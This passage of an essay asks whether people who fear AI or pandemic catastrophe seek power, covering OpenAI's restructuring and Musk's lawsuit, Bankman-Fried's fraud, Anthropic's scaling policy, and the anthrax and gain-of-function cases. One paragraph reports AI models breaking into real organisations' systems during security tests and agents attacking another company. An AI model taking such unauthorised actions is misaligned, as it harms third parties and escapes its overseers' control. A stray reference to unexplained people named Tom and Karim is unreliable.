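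The dismissal tested whether a board with a public mission could overrule a founder, and it could not once the staff took his side. Many of them were about to sell shares at a high price. But their letter doesn't prove they put money before safety, because the directors never told them safety was at stake. It does show how much the founders' early hiring mattered, because the board held the legal power but the company's value depended on employees who could leave.

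Six months later Sutskever left, as did Jan Leike, who had led the four-year project on superintelligence with him. Leike wrote that at OpenAI safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, had already resigned because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly when AGI arrived. Altman agreed with Leike that there was much more to do and said OpenAI was committed to doing it. The judgement of those who left carries weight because they had access that outsiders lacked, but employees who were satisfied with the company's approach to safety had no reason to resign over it, so the departures may not represent staff opinion.

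In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control over the business. It dropped the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring it completed that October removed the limit on investors' profits and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation and held a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) puts the whole company's value at $852 billion.

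OpenAI again explains the changes by its need for capital, which is probably true but only part of the explanation. Each change let the company raise more money, and each loosened a restraint that the founders had described in 2015 as a safeguard. The founders could accept each step without ceasing to believe in the danger or deciding that money mattered more, as long as they believed that falling behind would be worse.

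### Musk starts again

Musk wrote to Altman in February 2023 that he had not meant to hurt him by criticising OpenAI, but that "the fate of civilization is at stake". The following month, he and other signatories of an open letter asked every AI laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. OpenAI says he founded his own AI company, xAI, that same month.

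When Musk presented xAI that July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic, so he would try to build a version that cared about the truth. In 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10–20%. Nanda had given the same range and concluded from it that people should work on safety.

Musk's reasoning is the same as Altman's in 2015, with OpenAI in place of Google. It isn't hypocritical to ask everyone to stop and then compete when they refuse. xAI's first model was also weaker than GPT-4, so Musk did not break the pause the letter called for. But a pause would have given a newcomer six months to catch up, and OpenAI says his later lawsuit was meant to slow it down for xAI's benefit. xAI's legal form gives a little more evidence about his motives. He set it up as a public benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped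 that status by May 2024, around the time he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission.

### How the lawsuit ended

Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a charity and used them to enrich themselves. He sought as much as $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Fortune notes that he did not want the damages for himself. OpenAI (2025) asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to decide the main claims without a trial. She refused in January 2026, writing that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). Her ruling meant only that a jury should hear the evidence.

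After three weeks of testimony, the jury took less than two hours on 18 May to find that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charity claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim, and the harm he alleged had come before the cutoff dates in 2021 and 2022. Musk said he had understood only in 2023 how far OpenAI had changed. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had helped OpenAI. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jurors did not get past the first question on their form.

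So no court has found that OpenAI's founders betrayed its mission, or that they kept to it. Musk still says they stole a charity. OpenAI's lawyer called the case "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk promised to appeal, though the judge suggested he would find it difficult, according to Fortune (2026). In May, one part of the main case was still open, on whether OpenAI and Microsoft broke competition law. That summer, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported an appeal by xAI in a separate case about trade secrets.

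At the trial, Musk testified that in 2017 he had supported a profit-making arm but not one that overshadowed the nonprofit, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). This agrees with the notes of a call that September, in which he wanted to keep the nonprofit "in some form" and called it vital not to lose the moral high ground. His testimony doesn't explain why he needed most of the shares.

The documents support only part of the commenter's account of how these companies began. Legg, Altman and Musk accepted the danger, and Sutskever and Brockman wrote about it as a real possibility. None of them wrote that he would accept a greater chance of extinction in exchange for power. They thought they were reducing the danger or keeping AGI from someone worse. Those beliefs would suit anyone who wanted to run the most important company in the world, and the emails can't show whether the ambition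 came first. The founders' values clearly mattered on the question of who may hold power, since each was quicker to see the danger of a rival controlling AGI than the danger of controlling it himself.

### If they had stayed out

Whether the founders made the world more dangerous depends on what others would have done without them. There is a fairly good case that they made little difference. The breakthrough that persuaded most researchers to use large neural networks came in 2012 from a university group in Toronto that included Sutskever, and fears of extinction played no part in it. Google had its own AI team before it bought DeepMind, and Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Some large company would probably have built systems like these eventually, even without the founders.

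They may still have arrived sooner because of OpenAI. Google had a capable chatbot in 2021 but kept it from the general public until after ChatGPT's success in late 2022. OpenAI's early openness also helped the rival it existed to beat. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk, with some pride, that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms directly in its own results. Six months later Karpathy wrote that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing, "you might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy any advance at once and apply it on a larger scale.

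In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with no rivals has nothing to gain by skimping on safety, so a race begins only when a second team enters. In 2015 Altman and Musk regarded Google as far ahead, and they set out to give it a competitor. Musk's "extreme mental stress" at the thought of a DeepMind victory is close to what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, which makes every team in their model less careful.

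OpenAI's founders could answer that they accepted a race in order to avoid a monopoly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 10% chance that DeepMind would win alone and that this would lead to a permanent dictatorship, and that OpenAI's entry cut the chance to 5%. If such a dictatorship is half as bad as extinction, founding OpenAI was right as long as the race added less than 2.5 percentage points of extinction risk. For someone who thinks a dictatorship is only a tenth as bad, the limit is half a point. The emails that are public contain no calculation of this kind, so we can't tell how much extra danger the founders thought they were accepting.

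They also did things that less worried founders might not have done. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg and Leike, published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. The method became one of the main tools for making AI do what people want, but it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, so it probably helped speed up the race. ChatGPT alarmed governments as well as rivals, and within a year of its launch 28 countries had signed a declaration on the dangers of advanced AI.

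Altman's claim that AI would "happen anyway" became more plausible with each new founder. When Legg and Hassabis started DeepMind, few serious laboratories were aiming at AGI. Legg expected human-level AI by about 2028 because computing was getting cheaper, but he could not point to a rival who was about to build it. Five years later Altman could point to DeepMind, and in 2023 Musk could point to OpenAI. By then one founder's restraint would not have stopped the race, partly because earlier founders had gone ahead with their own laboratories.

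## Do people who share the movement's values seek power too?

Someone who wants allies to share values can say that OpenAI's founders lacked the right ones, since few of them called themselves effective altruists. If so, people who held the movement's values should have behaved differently once they had money or powerful technology. Sam Bankman-Fried was for a time the largest source of money committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Several of Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI over safety and trust, had close ties to effective altruism.

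### A donor who wanted to maximise

Bankman-Fried joined the movement much as its recruiters would hope. As a physics student at MIT, he met MacAskill, who told him about earning to give, or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. He became a trader, and in 2016 he took the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least a tenth of his income. He founded a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and an exchange, FTX, in 2019. By early 2022 he was worth tens of billions of dollars on paper and said he would give away almost all of it.

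In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he was a fairly pure Benthamite, or total, utilitarian, and he said yes. He said he wasn't very compelled by research on extending life, because the world can replace people who die. That is nearly the opposite of Barnett's reason for wanting AI soon.

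He told 80,000 Hours that he had given away $50–100 million. The largest part went to lobbying Congress and some states to prepare for pandemics. Some of it went through Guarding Against Pandemics, a group in which, as he pointed out to Cowen, his brother was heavily involved. His new foundation aimed to give at least $100 million in 2022.

Sam Bankman-Fried was the second-largest public donor to Joe Biden's 2020 campaign. In 2022 a committee he funded spent over $10 million trying to get Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who wanted to work on pandemics, into Congress, but Flynn lost the primary. Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm Alameda, later testified that he gave himself a 5% chance of becoming president. He had reason to want friends in Congress both as an altruist who thought governments neglected pandemics and as the owner of a financial company that Congress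 might regulate.

### The double-or-nothing game

Cowen asked whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about the welfare of the world, caring only about the average result of a gamble and not how widely the results vary. Bankman-Fried felt very strongly that the answer was yes. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried wanted to assume that the second Earth would really double the value, and he doubted that anyone could know the odds, but he didn't object when Cowen concluded that Bankman-Fried would keep playing. When Cowen said this would gamble the world into nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

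One round turns one Earth into 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 Earths on average, so a risk-neutral player accepts. In the next round the odds are the same and the stake is larger, so he accepts again. After n rounds, the chance that anything is left is 0.51ⁿ, and the average number of Earths is 1.02ⁿ.

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths, if anything is left | Average number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
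| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 35 | About 1 in 17 billion | About 34 billion | 2.00 |

At every point in the game, playing one more round has a higher average payoff than stopping, so a risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop, even though playing forever is certain to leave him with nothing.

Nobody in this game wants power, and the player can think extinction is the worst thing that could happen. He accepts a 49% chance of it because he also counts the good lives on the second Earth. Someone with a person-affecting view would refuse the first round, since creating new people would not make up for the deaths of existing ones. In Barnett's example the more cautious choice was better on the total view, but here the gamble is better. Screening recruits for longtermism would therefore not necessarily select cautious people.

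Bankman-Fried reasoned about money in a similar way. An ordinary person gains much less from a second fortune than from the first, but a donor can keep using more money to help people. He thought he could give away at least $100 billion before running out of good uses for it. He completely agreed when Rob Wiblin, his interviewer at 80,000 Hours, said that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist.

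He founded FTX on this basis. He was the most optimistic person at Alameda about the exchange, and he gave it only a 20% chance of any success. But the biggest exchanges made a few billion dollars a year, so he valued the attempt at about $1 billion even after heavy discounting. Nothing was wrong with that bet, because the people who stood to lose were investors who had chosen to take part.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he expected people who try to help the world to be over-represented among the most successful, and perhaps also among the least. If 1,000 altruists each played ten rounds of Cowen's game with their own savings, about one would have any money left, and that person would have 1,024 times what they started with. The others would be broke and probably obscure. So the largest donor to a movement that encourages such bets is likely to be someone who kept betting long after most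 people would have stopped.

### The fraud and the appeals

FTX collapsed in November 2022. Customers had lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to Judge Lewis Kaplan. Bankman-Fried had moved customers' deposits to Alameda and spent them. The Associated Press's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026) quotes the court's finding that he used FTX "as his own personal piggy bank" for property, political contributions and investments while telling customers their money was safe. A jury convicted him in 2023 on seven counts of fraud, conspiracy and money laundering, and Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

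Bankman-Fried has asked the Supreme Court to overturn his conviction. He argues that his companies were only "temporarily illiquid" and always had enough assets to repay customers, who have since got their money back with interest, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026). But the bankruptcy process valued their claims at the low prices of November 2022, so customers who had held cryptocurrency missed its later rise. The appeals court rejected his argument in June 2026, holding that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return" it, as ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) reports. The Supreme Court has yet to decide whether to hear the case. He has also asked President Trump for a pardon, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried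 Seeks Trump Pardon On FTX Fraud Conviction*.

An altruist who accepts risky bets could reason his way to fraud. Suppose he could secretly stake $8 billion of customers' money on an investment that would either earn another $8 billion for good causes or lose everything. He thinks a dollar does ten times as much good in his hands as in a customer's, so he counts the customers' possible loss as only $0.8 billion. The gamble then looks worthwhile if its chance of success is above 9%. If failure would also cost him a $10 billion fortune that he meant to donate, the chance must be above 57%. These numbers are invented, but only his estimate of the odds restrains someone who reasons this way, unlike a person who refuses to take other people's deposits whatever the odds.

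His skill at estimating odds therefore mattered a great deal. Nate Silver, a forecaster who interviewed him for a book, told Fortune (2024) that Bankman-Fried was "actually not a very good calculator of odds" and was also willing to gamble everything. Early in 2022, Bankman-Fried had put his chance of ending up with less than $1 billion to give away at under 10%. If Silver is right, the failure was partly an error about facts, although better judgement might only have led Bankman-Fried to choose a fraud that worked.

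### Whether he meant it

Some effective altruists concluded that Bankman-Fried had never shared their values. A few days after the collapse, Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, asked him by message whether the ethics had been mostly a front. He said yes, but added that it wasn't all of it. He later said he had meant companies' public shows of virtue, not his giving. Judge Kaplan found that he had repeatedly lied under oath at his trial, so his own account is weak evidence either way.

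Ellison's testimony suggests that Bankman-Fried sincerely held alarming views. She said he had told her that he was a utilitarian and that rules against lying and stealing did not fit within that view. She also testified that he said he would flip a coin if tails destroyed the world and heads made it more than twice as good. She had pleaded guilty and was hoping for a lighter sentence in return for testifying, but he had accepted much the same bet in a public conversation with Cowen before anyone had accused him of a crime.

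Bankman-Fried had also begun giving long before he was famous, and he was a vegan who lived with roommates. Wiblin, who had known him for years, told listeners he did not doubt that Bankman-Fried would give the money away, because Bankman-Fried couldn't care less about fast cars or a yacht. 80,000 Hours has since added a notice above the interview withdrawing its endorsement of him. Wiblin was looking for a temptation to spend money on luxuries, and he may well have been right that Bankman-Fried felt none. But a man with modest tastes can want political influence as much as anyone, and Kaplan said at the sentencing that Bankman-Fried had wanted a great deal of it.

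If Bankman-Fried was sincere, his altruism did not stop him from taking other people's money, and it may have helped him justify it. If he was pretending, he fooled experienced members of the movement for about a decade, and a recruiter would have had little chance of catching him in an hour-long interview. His conduct would then reflect less badly on the movement's values, but either possibility counts against screening for them.

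### The danger of maximising

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described a related danger two months before FTX collapsed, in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022). He argued that maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are really sure you have picked the right thing. Effective altruists try to maximise the good, but they can't measure it and disagree about what it is. He thought it was at best unclear whether utilitarianism implies that people should keep their promises when a better use of their time comes along.

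He then supposed that 80% of the movement's utilitarians thought their theory supported honesty and 20% thought it didn't. He expected such a community to have noticeably low integrity, partly because the dishonest minority would make honesty less worthwhile for everyone else. In a team of five people picked at random from it, the chance that all five were honest would be about one in three.

Karnofsky argued that a good goal can still do damage when thousands of people adopt it, because some of them will pursue it badly. This was his answer to the objection that a competent maximiser would be honest, since dishonesty does so much harm. He thought most effective altruists avoided doing such damage because they were reasonable people with a mixed set of values, and that they had integrity more in spite of utilitarianism than because of it. After the collapse, he said he would write that part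 less reassuringly.

One reader replied that effective altruists are pushed more strongly towards moderation, because they want other people to like them, mostly grew up with ordinary morality, and are afraid of embarrassing the movement. That seems true of most members, but the pressure works through friends and colleagues who can object, and it weakens when someone becomes rich enough to employ them. In 2018 several of Alameda's managers, who were also effective altruists, clashed with Bankman-Fried over his conduct and his handling of risk. They left, and he kept the company. *Time* reported in 2023 that some of them had warned leaders of the movement about him.

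### Anthropic's case for joining the race

Bankman-Fried's best-known investment was the $500 million his companies put into Anthropic in 2022. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. He was an early signatory of the Giving What We Can pledge. The first investors included Tallinn and Moskovitz, another major donor to existential risk work. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined the company in 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, he has acknowledged the marriage as a conflict of interest. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she doesn't identify with the term effective altruism, so the company's leaders might dispute being described as part of the movement. But they came from its social circle and shared its view of the danger.

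Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that he and his colleagues left OpenAI because they had their own view of how to make AI safe and didn't think it was productive to argue with someone else's. In 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the leaders of an AI company have to be trustworthy and sincere, or the people working for them are contributing to something bad. His claim is about values, so Anthropic is an unusually direct test of whether having the right ones helps.

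In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need such models to study them. It also hoped to influence other companies and governments. The company has often said that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have careful developers at the frontier.

Critics, including campaigners for a pause, say this is the argument Altman made to Musk in 2015. The company to beat then was Google, and by 2021 it was also OpenAI. The resemblance doesn't make the argument wrong, and a race that has already started is a better reason to join than one that may start later. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, an extra team usually adds to the danger, so Anthropic's case depends on whether it changes how its rivals behave. There is some evidence that it did. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023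 on when it would stop training or releasing models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable policies by May 2024.

Anthropic also held back once when it could have gained by going first. It had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT, but used it for safety research and did not release it until 2023, saying it did not want to speed up progress in AI. But in April 2023 *TechCrunch* reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic said that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Tom could have written that, but so could Karim if he was trying to persuade investors who cared mainly about the prize.

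### What Anthropic did with its promises

Under its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sorted models into levels of danger and promised to pause rather than go beyond a level without the safeguards for it. A rewritten version took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company would instead publish safety plans and risk reports.

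Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. A company far ahead loses little by pausing, so the old promise was most valuable when Anthropic was level with its rivals, and the new version doesn't cover that situation. Similarly, in the race model, a leader who knows its rivals' strength takes precautions only in proportion to its lead. Anthropic's leaders could have made this change because they came to believe something different about what competitors would do, without caring any less about extinction.

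They have been firmer about some uses of their technology. In the same week, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The government told its agencies to stop using the company's products. The refusal is better evidence than a statement of principle because it risked revenue and the government's goodwill. In 2025, though, Amodei had told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, even though this would probably enrich dictators. According to *Wired*, which obtained his message, he said it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever profit from the company's success.

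On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks. These measures delayed its work somewhat, but they were much narrower than a halt to building new models. OpenAI also paused part of its training that August, after its agents had attacked another company. Both companies stopped some work after an embarrassing failure, so any distinctive values Anthropic's founders had are hard to detect in this comparison.

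On 12 September Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators, coordinate on the pace of progress and seek cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators whatever others did. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, while Musk posted "Dario is right". Reuters reported that Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay.

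Anthropic can argue that slowing down unilaterally would achieve little. That is consistent with what it said in February and with Gan's model, in which rivals only partly follow a company that holds back. Critics can reply that every company in the race could say the same, and that a slower race would suit a company already near the front. The White House accord, which Anthropic signed later that month, is voluntary. Neither the essay nor the accord has yet required Anthropic to give up a large advantage, so it is too early to say whether it would.

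### How good intentions look from outside

Anthropic's staff may know that they mean well, but other people can't check. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, made this point about the whole field in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to take actions that greatly increase its power. His examples included raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, and favouring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants. He said this did not imply that anyone was selfish, or even that the strategies were mistaken.

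Ngo thought the community sought power more than most advocacy groups do. Its members judge actions by their results, and power is useful for almost any result. They also feel that time is short and that others won't act until it is too late. But outsiders can rarely tell a good reason for gathering power from an excuse, so they resist anyone who gathers it. Critics of AI safety have attacked its dependence on billionaires, for example, and a rival movement has formed to defend openly published AI models.

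Some readers objected that Ngo's employer was seeking more power than any group in history, and that much of what he described was an attempt to stop it. Ngo replied that people already expect companies to seek power. Others doubted the comparison with other movements, since environmentalists have also wanted to reorganise society. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, argued that asking a government to restrain AI companies does not put the person who asks in charge. Ngo thought it partly does, because safety experts would advise on which models to allow. Habryka's distinction still seems important, because a campaigner who wins a new law influences how officials apply it but can't use the technology herself, as Anthropic can.

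Ngo suggested informing the public, building institutions that stop power from becoming too concentrated, and caring less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI. He argued that as the danger becomes more obvious, it matters more that decision-makers are competent and can respond sensibly under stress. On that view, a recruiter who asks only for belief in the risk selects for something that will soon be common, and one who asks for the movement's values may make outsiders more suspicious. He later added that people who think it is their job to ensure that things go well will be drawn towards controlling others, because others might spoil the plan. A later reviewer thought the advice had little practical value, because AI would divide American politics whatever the safety community did.

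Nate Soares of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute is more willing to let a few people act. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), he says he would prefer a competent worldwide effort but doesn't expect one, so whoever is first able to build AGI safely may have to use it to stop others from building a dangerous version. He also thinks it would be wrong for that group to decide what happens next. Modern people would not want to live under morals the Romans had fixed for all time, and people today may be just as mistaken. He therefore thinks the group should end the immediate danger and then hand the larger decisions to a process that leaves room for moral progress.

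Soares gives several reasons to think the builders would hand over power. One is that anyone able to solve such a hard technical problem would probably also be sane enough to see why they should. Another is that serious safety researchers already assume it shouldn't matter which of them does the job. But those researchers had no such power when he wrote. Sutskever and Brockman also said that no one person should control AGI, and then nearly accepted terms they thought would allow it.

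A commenter objected that no neutral process exists. Someone has to decide whose wishes count and how to combine them, and those choices will reflect the builders' own values. The commenter found this tolerable as long as the builders admitted it. A defender of Soares replied that reflection would probably lead people to agree on the questions that matter most, such as slavery, and that they could live differently where they still disagreed. Even if that is right, everyone else would have to rely on the builders to start the process. Soares asks the builders for restraint after they have gained the power to ignore everyone else, when no outsider could enforce it.

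### Which values were missing

Two cases can't show how often people with the movement's values misuse power. Both are well known because the people in them became powerful, while thousands of effective altruists who donate or do research never face a comparable temptation. Moskovitz has donated heavily to the movement for over a decade without any similar scandal. It's also unclear whether Bankman-Fried's philosophy made fraud more likely. Do Kwon and Alex Mashinsky, two other cryptocurrency founders, also went to prison for fraud, and neither was an effective altruist. The two cases do show that professing these values isn't enough to make someone safe to leave unsupervised.

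Dividing moral agreement into its four parts gives a more exact idea of what failed, or might fail.

| Part of moral agreement | Bankman-Fried | Anthropic's founders |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcomes are good | Professed the movement's views, in an extreme form | Broadly shared them |
| How much others count | Disputed: he gave millions away, but also spent customers' money on himself | They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but much of it is still to be given |
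| Which means are ruled out | Missing, according to the verdict and Ellison's testimony | No comparable wrong, but a disputed change to a public promise |
| Who may hold power | He controlled both the exchange and the firm that took its customers' money | They want limits on everyone, but have kept building in the meantime |

Bankman-Fried's case shows that agreement about outcomes gives little protection. Refusing to lie or to take customers' money would have protected FTX's customers, whatever he believed about future generations. Ngo drew a similar lesson in a later talk, where he said people need firm rules once they start building large organisations. He didn't think rules would be enough in politics, where few lines are clear, and he put more trust in good character there.

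Anthropic's position is closer to that of OpenAI's founders. Its leaders expect AI to be dangerous and have said repeatedly that no company should decide the future alone, but until others agree to slow down, they are using their own judgement about how fast to go. According to NDTV, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. Amodei seems to agree with him that the danger is real, but is still building AI.

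## Has the same thing happened in pandemic or nuclear risk?

One commenter on Nanda's post accused the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI of trading safety for power, but knew of no such case in biology. The anthrax letters of 2001 may be one. They killed five people and made 17 others ill, and the US government concluded that one of its own experts on protecting people from anthrax had sent them.

### The anthrax letters

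Someone posted the anthrax letters to two senators and several news organisations in the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The FBI spent years investigating a former army scientist, Steven Hatfill, who was not involved, and the government paid him $5.8 million. Investigators then turned to Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory in Maryland for over 20 years. He died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Ivins had acted alone.

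According to the summary, Ivins was afraid in the summer of 2001 that the vaccine programme was about to end. The army's existing vaccine kept failing its quality tests, and critics blamed it for illnesses among soldiers who had fought in the Gulf War. After the attacks his programme was "suddenly rejuvenated", and regulators approved the vaccine within months. In the Department of Justice's *Transcript of Amerithrax Investigation Press Conference* (2008), the US Attorney Jeff Taylor had already said that "one theory" was that Ivins wanted people to realise they needed the vaccine. The government also thought his serious mental illness helped explain the crime.

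If that theory is right, Ivins believed in the danger, worked to reduce it, and then brought it about to save the research programme that was his life's work. That is a much smaller prize than control of AGI, but he would still have put other people at risk to keep it.

His former managers reject the motive. Gerard Andrews, who ran his division, says in ProPublica's *New evidence disputes case against Bruce E. Ivins* that Ivins had no reason to worry about his future that summer. He was mainly working on a replacement for the troubled vaccine, and the Pentagon had approved a year's funding for it and planned to invest well over $15 million more. Ivins also shared the patent on the new vaccine, which might one day have earned him up to $150,000 a year. He received at least $6,000 and said he gave most of it to colleagues. His lawyer said prosecutors had told him privately that they didn't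 think money was the motive.

It isn't certain that Ivins sent the letters. The FBI asked the National Research Council to review its scientific work. The genetic evidence was consistent with the FBI's claim that the anthrax came from a flask in Ivins's care, but it did not rule out other sources, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The review committee took no view on his guilt, and prosecutors had other evidence, including long nights alone in the laboratory that he could not explain. Claire Fraser-Liggett, whose genetic work was an important part of the case, told ProPublica that she would have voted to acquit him. The lead prosecutor was sure that a jury would have convicted him. The journalist David Willman, who harshly criticized the FBI's early mistakes, also concluded that Ivins was guilty and wanted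 to save his vaccine, according to St. Louis Public Radio (2011).

Even if Ivins was guilty, the crime of one very ill man is weak evidence of what ambition does to other scientists. It better illustrates the risk of giving people access to dangerous pathogens. People who protect the public from a pathogen usually have to work with it, so a biodefence laboratory gives its staff the means to do harm. The FBI even asked Ivins to examine the powder from one of the letters. Asking him whether he took anthrax seriously would have revealed nothing, and asking about his character might not have helped either. The best man at his wedding said he "wouldn't hurt a fly". A scientist he had stalked years earlier thought of him as soon as the FBI appealed for help, but investigators didn't focus on him until much later.

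Whoever sent the anthrax letters, the biodefence field benefited from them. Congress approved billions of dollars for biodefence, and one company won an $877.5 million contract for a new anthrax vaccine, although the government cancelled the contract when the company couldn't deliver on time. People who sell protection gain when the public is frightened, but hardly any of them would cause a disaster for that reason.

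### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

A much larger group of scientists faces a milder version of the same accusation. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and the disputed kind makes a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. The argument became public in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka announced they had each made a bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. By 2014 scientists had formed two rival groups, one calling for limits and the other defending the work. The US government stopped funding some of this research that year and started again in 2017.

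Both sides of the debate over gain-of-function research think pandemics are a grave danger. Defenders say the experiments help scientists develop vaccines and predict how viruses will evolve, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. Critics answer that a laboratory accident could start the kind of pandemic the work is meant to prevent. Jay Bhattacharya, who runs the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, said in May 2025 that such research "does not protect us from pandemics".

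Critics also distrust the people who judge the danger, because most experts on these experiments are scientists whose grants, reputations and friendships depend on similar work. A virologist who called such work reckless might lose them.

Suppose a virologist thinks that an experiment has a one in a million chance of starting a pandemic that kills ten million people, and a one in 100,000 chance of leading to a vaccine that saves ten million. By her estimates, the experiment kills 10 people and saves 100 on average, so she should go ahead even if she doesn't care about her career. But if wanting to continue has led her to underestimate the chance of a pandemic by more than a factor of ten, the experiment does more harm than good on average. Nobody can measure chances that small, so she could easily make such a mistake without noticing.

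Most virologists in this position are probably not seeking power beyond keeping their grants and having a say in the rules, which most professions want. They have a conflict of interest, but they can still be honest and right. Their critics may have interests too. The Trump administration, for example, has a political reason to find this research dangerous, because it blames a Chinese laboratory for COVID-19, whose origin remains disputed.

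The administration has now imposed its view on federal funding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, President Trump signed an order on 5 May 2025, the day before an older policy was due to take effect, and told his science office to replace that policy within 120 days. The deadline passed with no new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

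The White House approved the policy on 20 July 2026 and published it eight days later. It ends federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and for certain kinds of research abroad. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that oversight used to start from a list of regulated pathogens and now starts from what could go wrong. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the restrictions could make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) had similar fears. The government replies that scientists may still develop vaccines and treatments.

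ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by the federal office for health emergencies, describes a policy under which researchers, their institutions and their funders must each confirm that a project falls outside the banned categories, and an independent body will review potentially dangerous work. These checks are a sensible response to a conflict of interest, because nobody has to decide whether a particular virologist is selfish, but they do less to settle an honest disagreement. Outside reviewers have to estimate the same tiny chances, often with less knowledge of the experiments. They are also biased toward caution, because the public would blame them for an accident but not for a vaccine that nobody developed.

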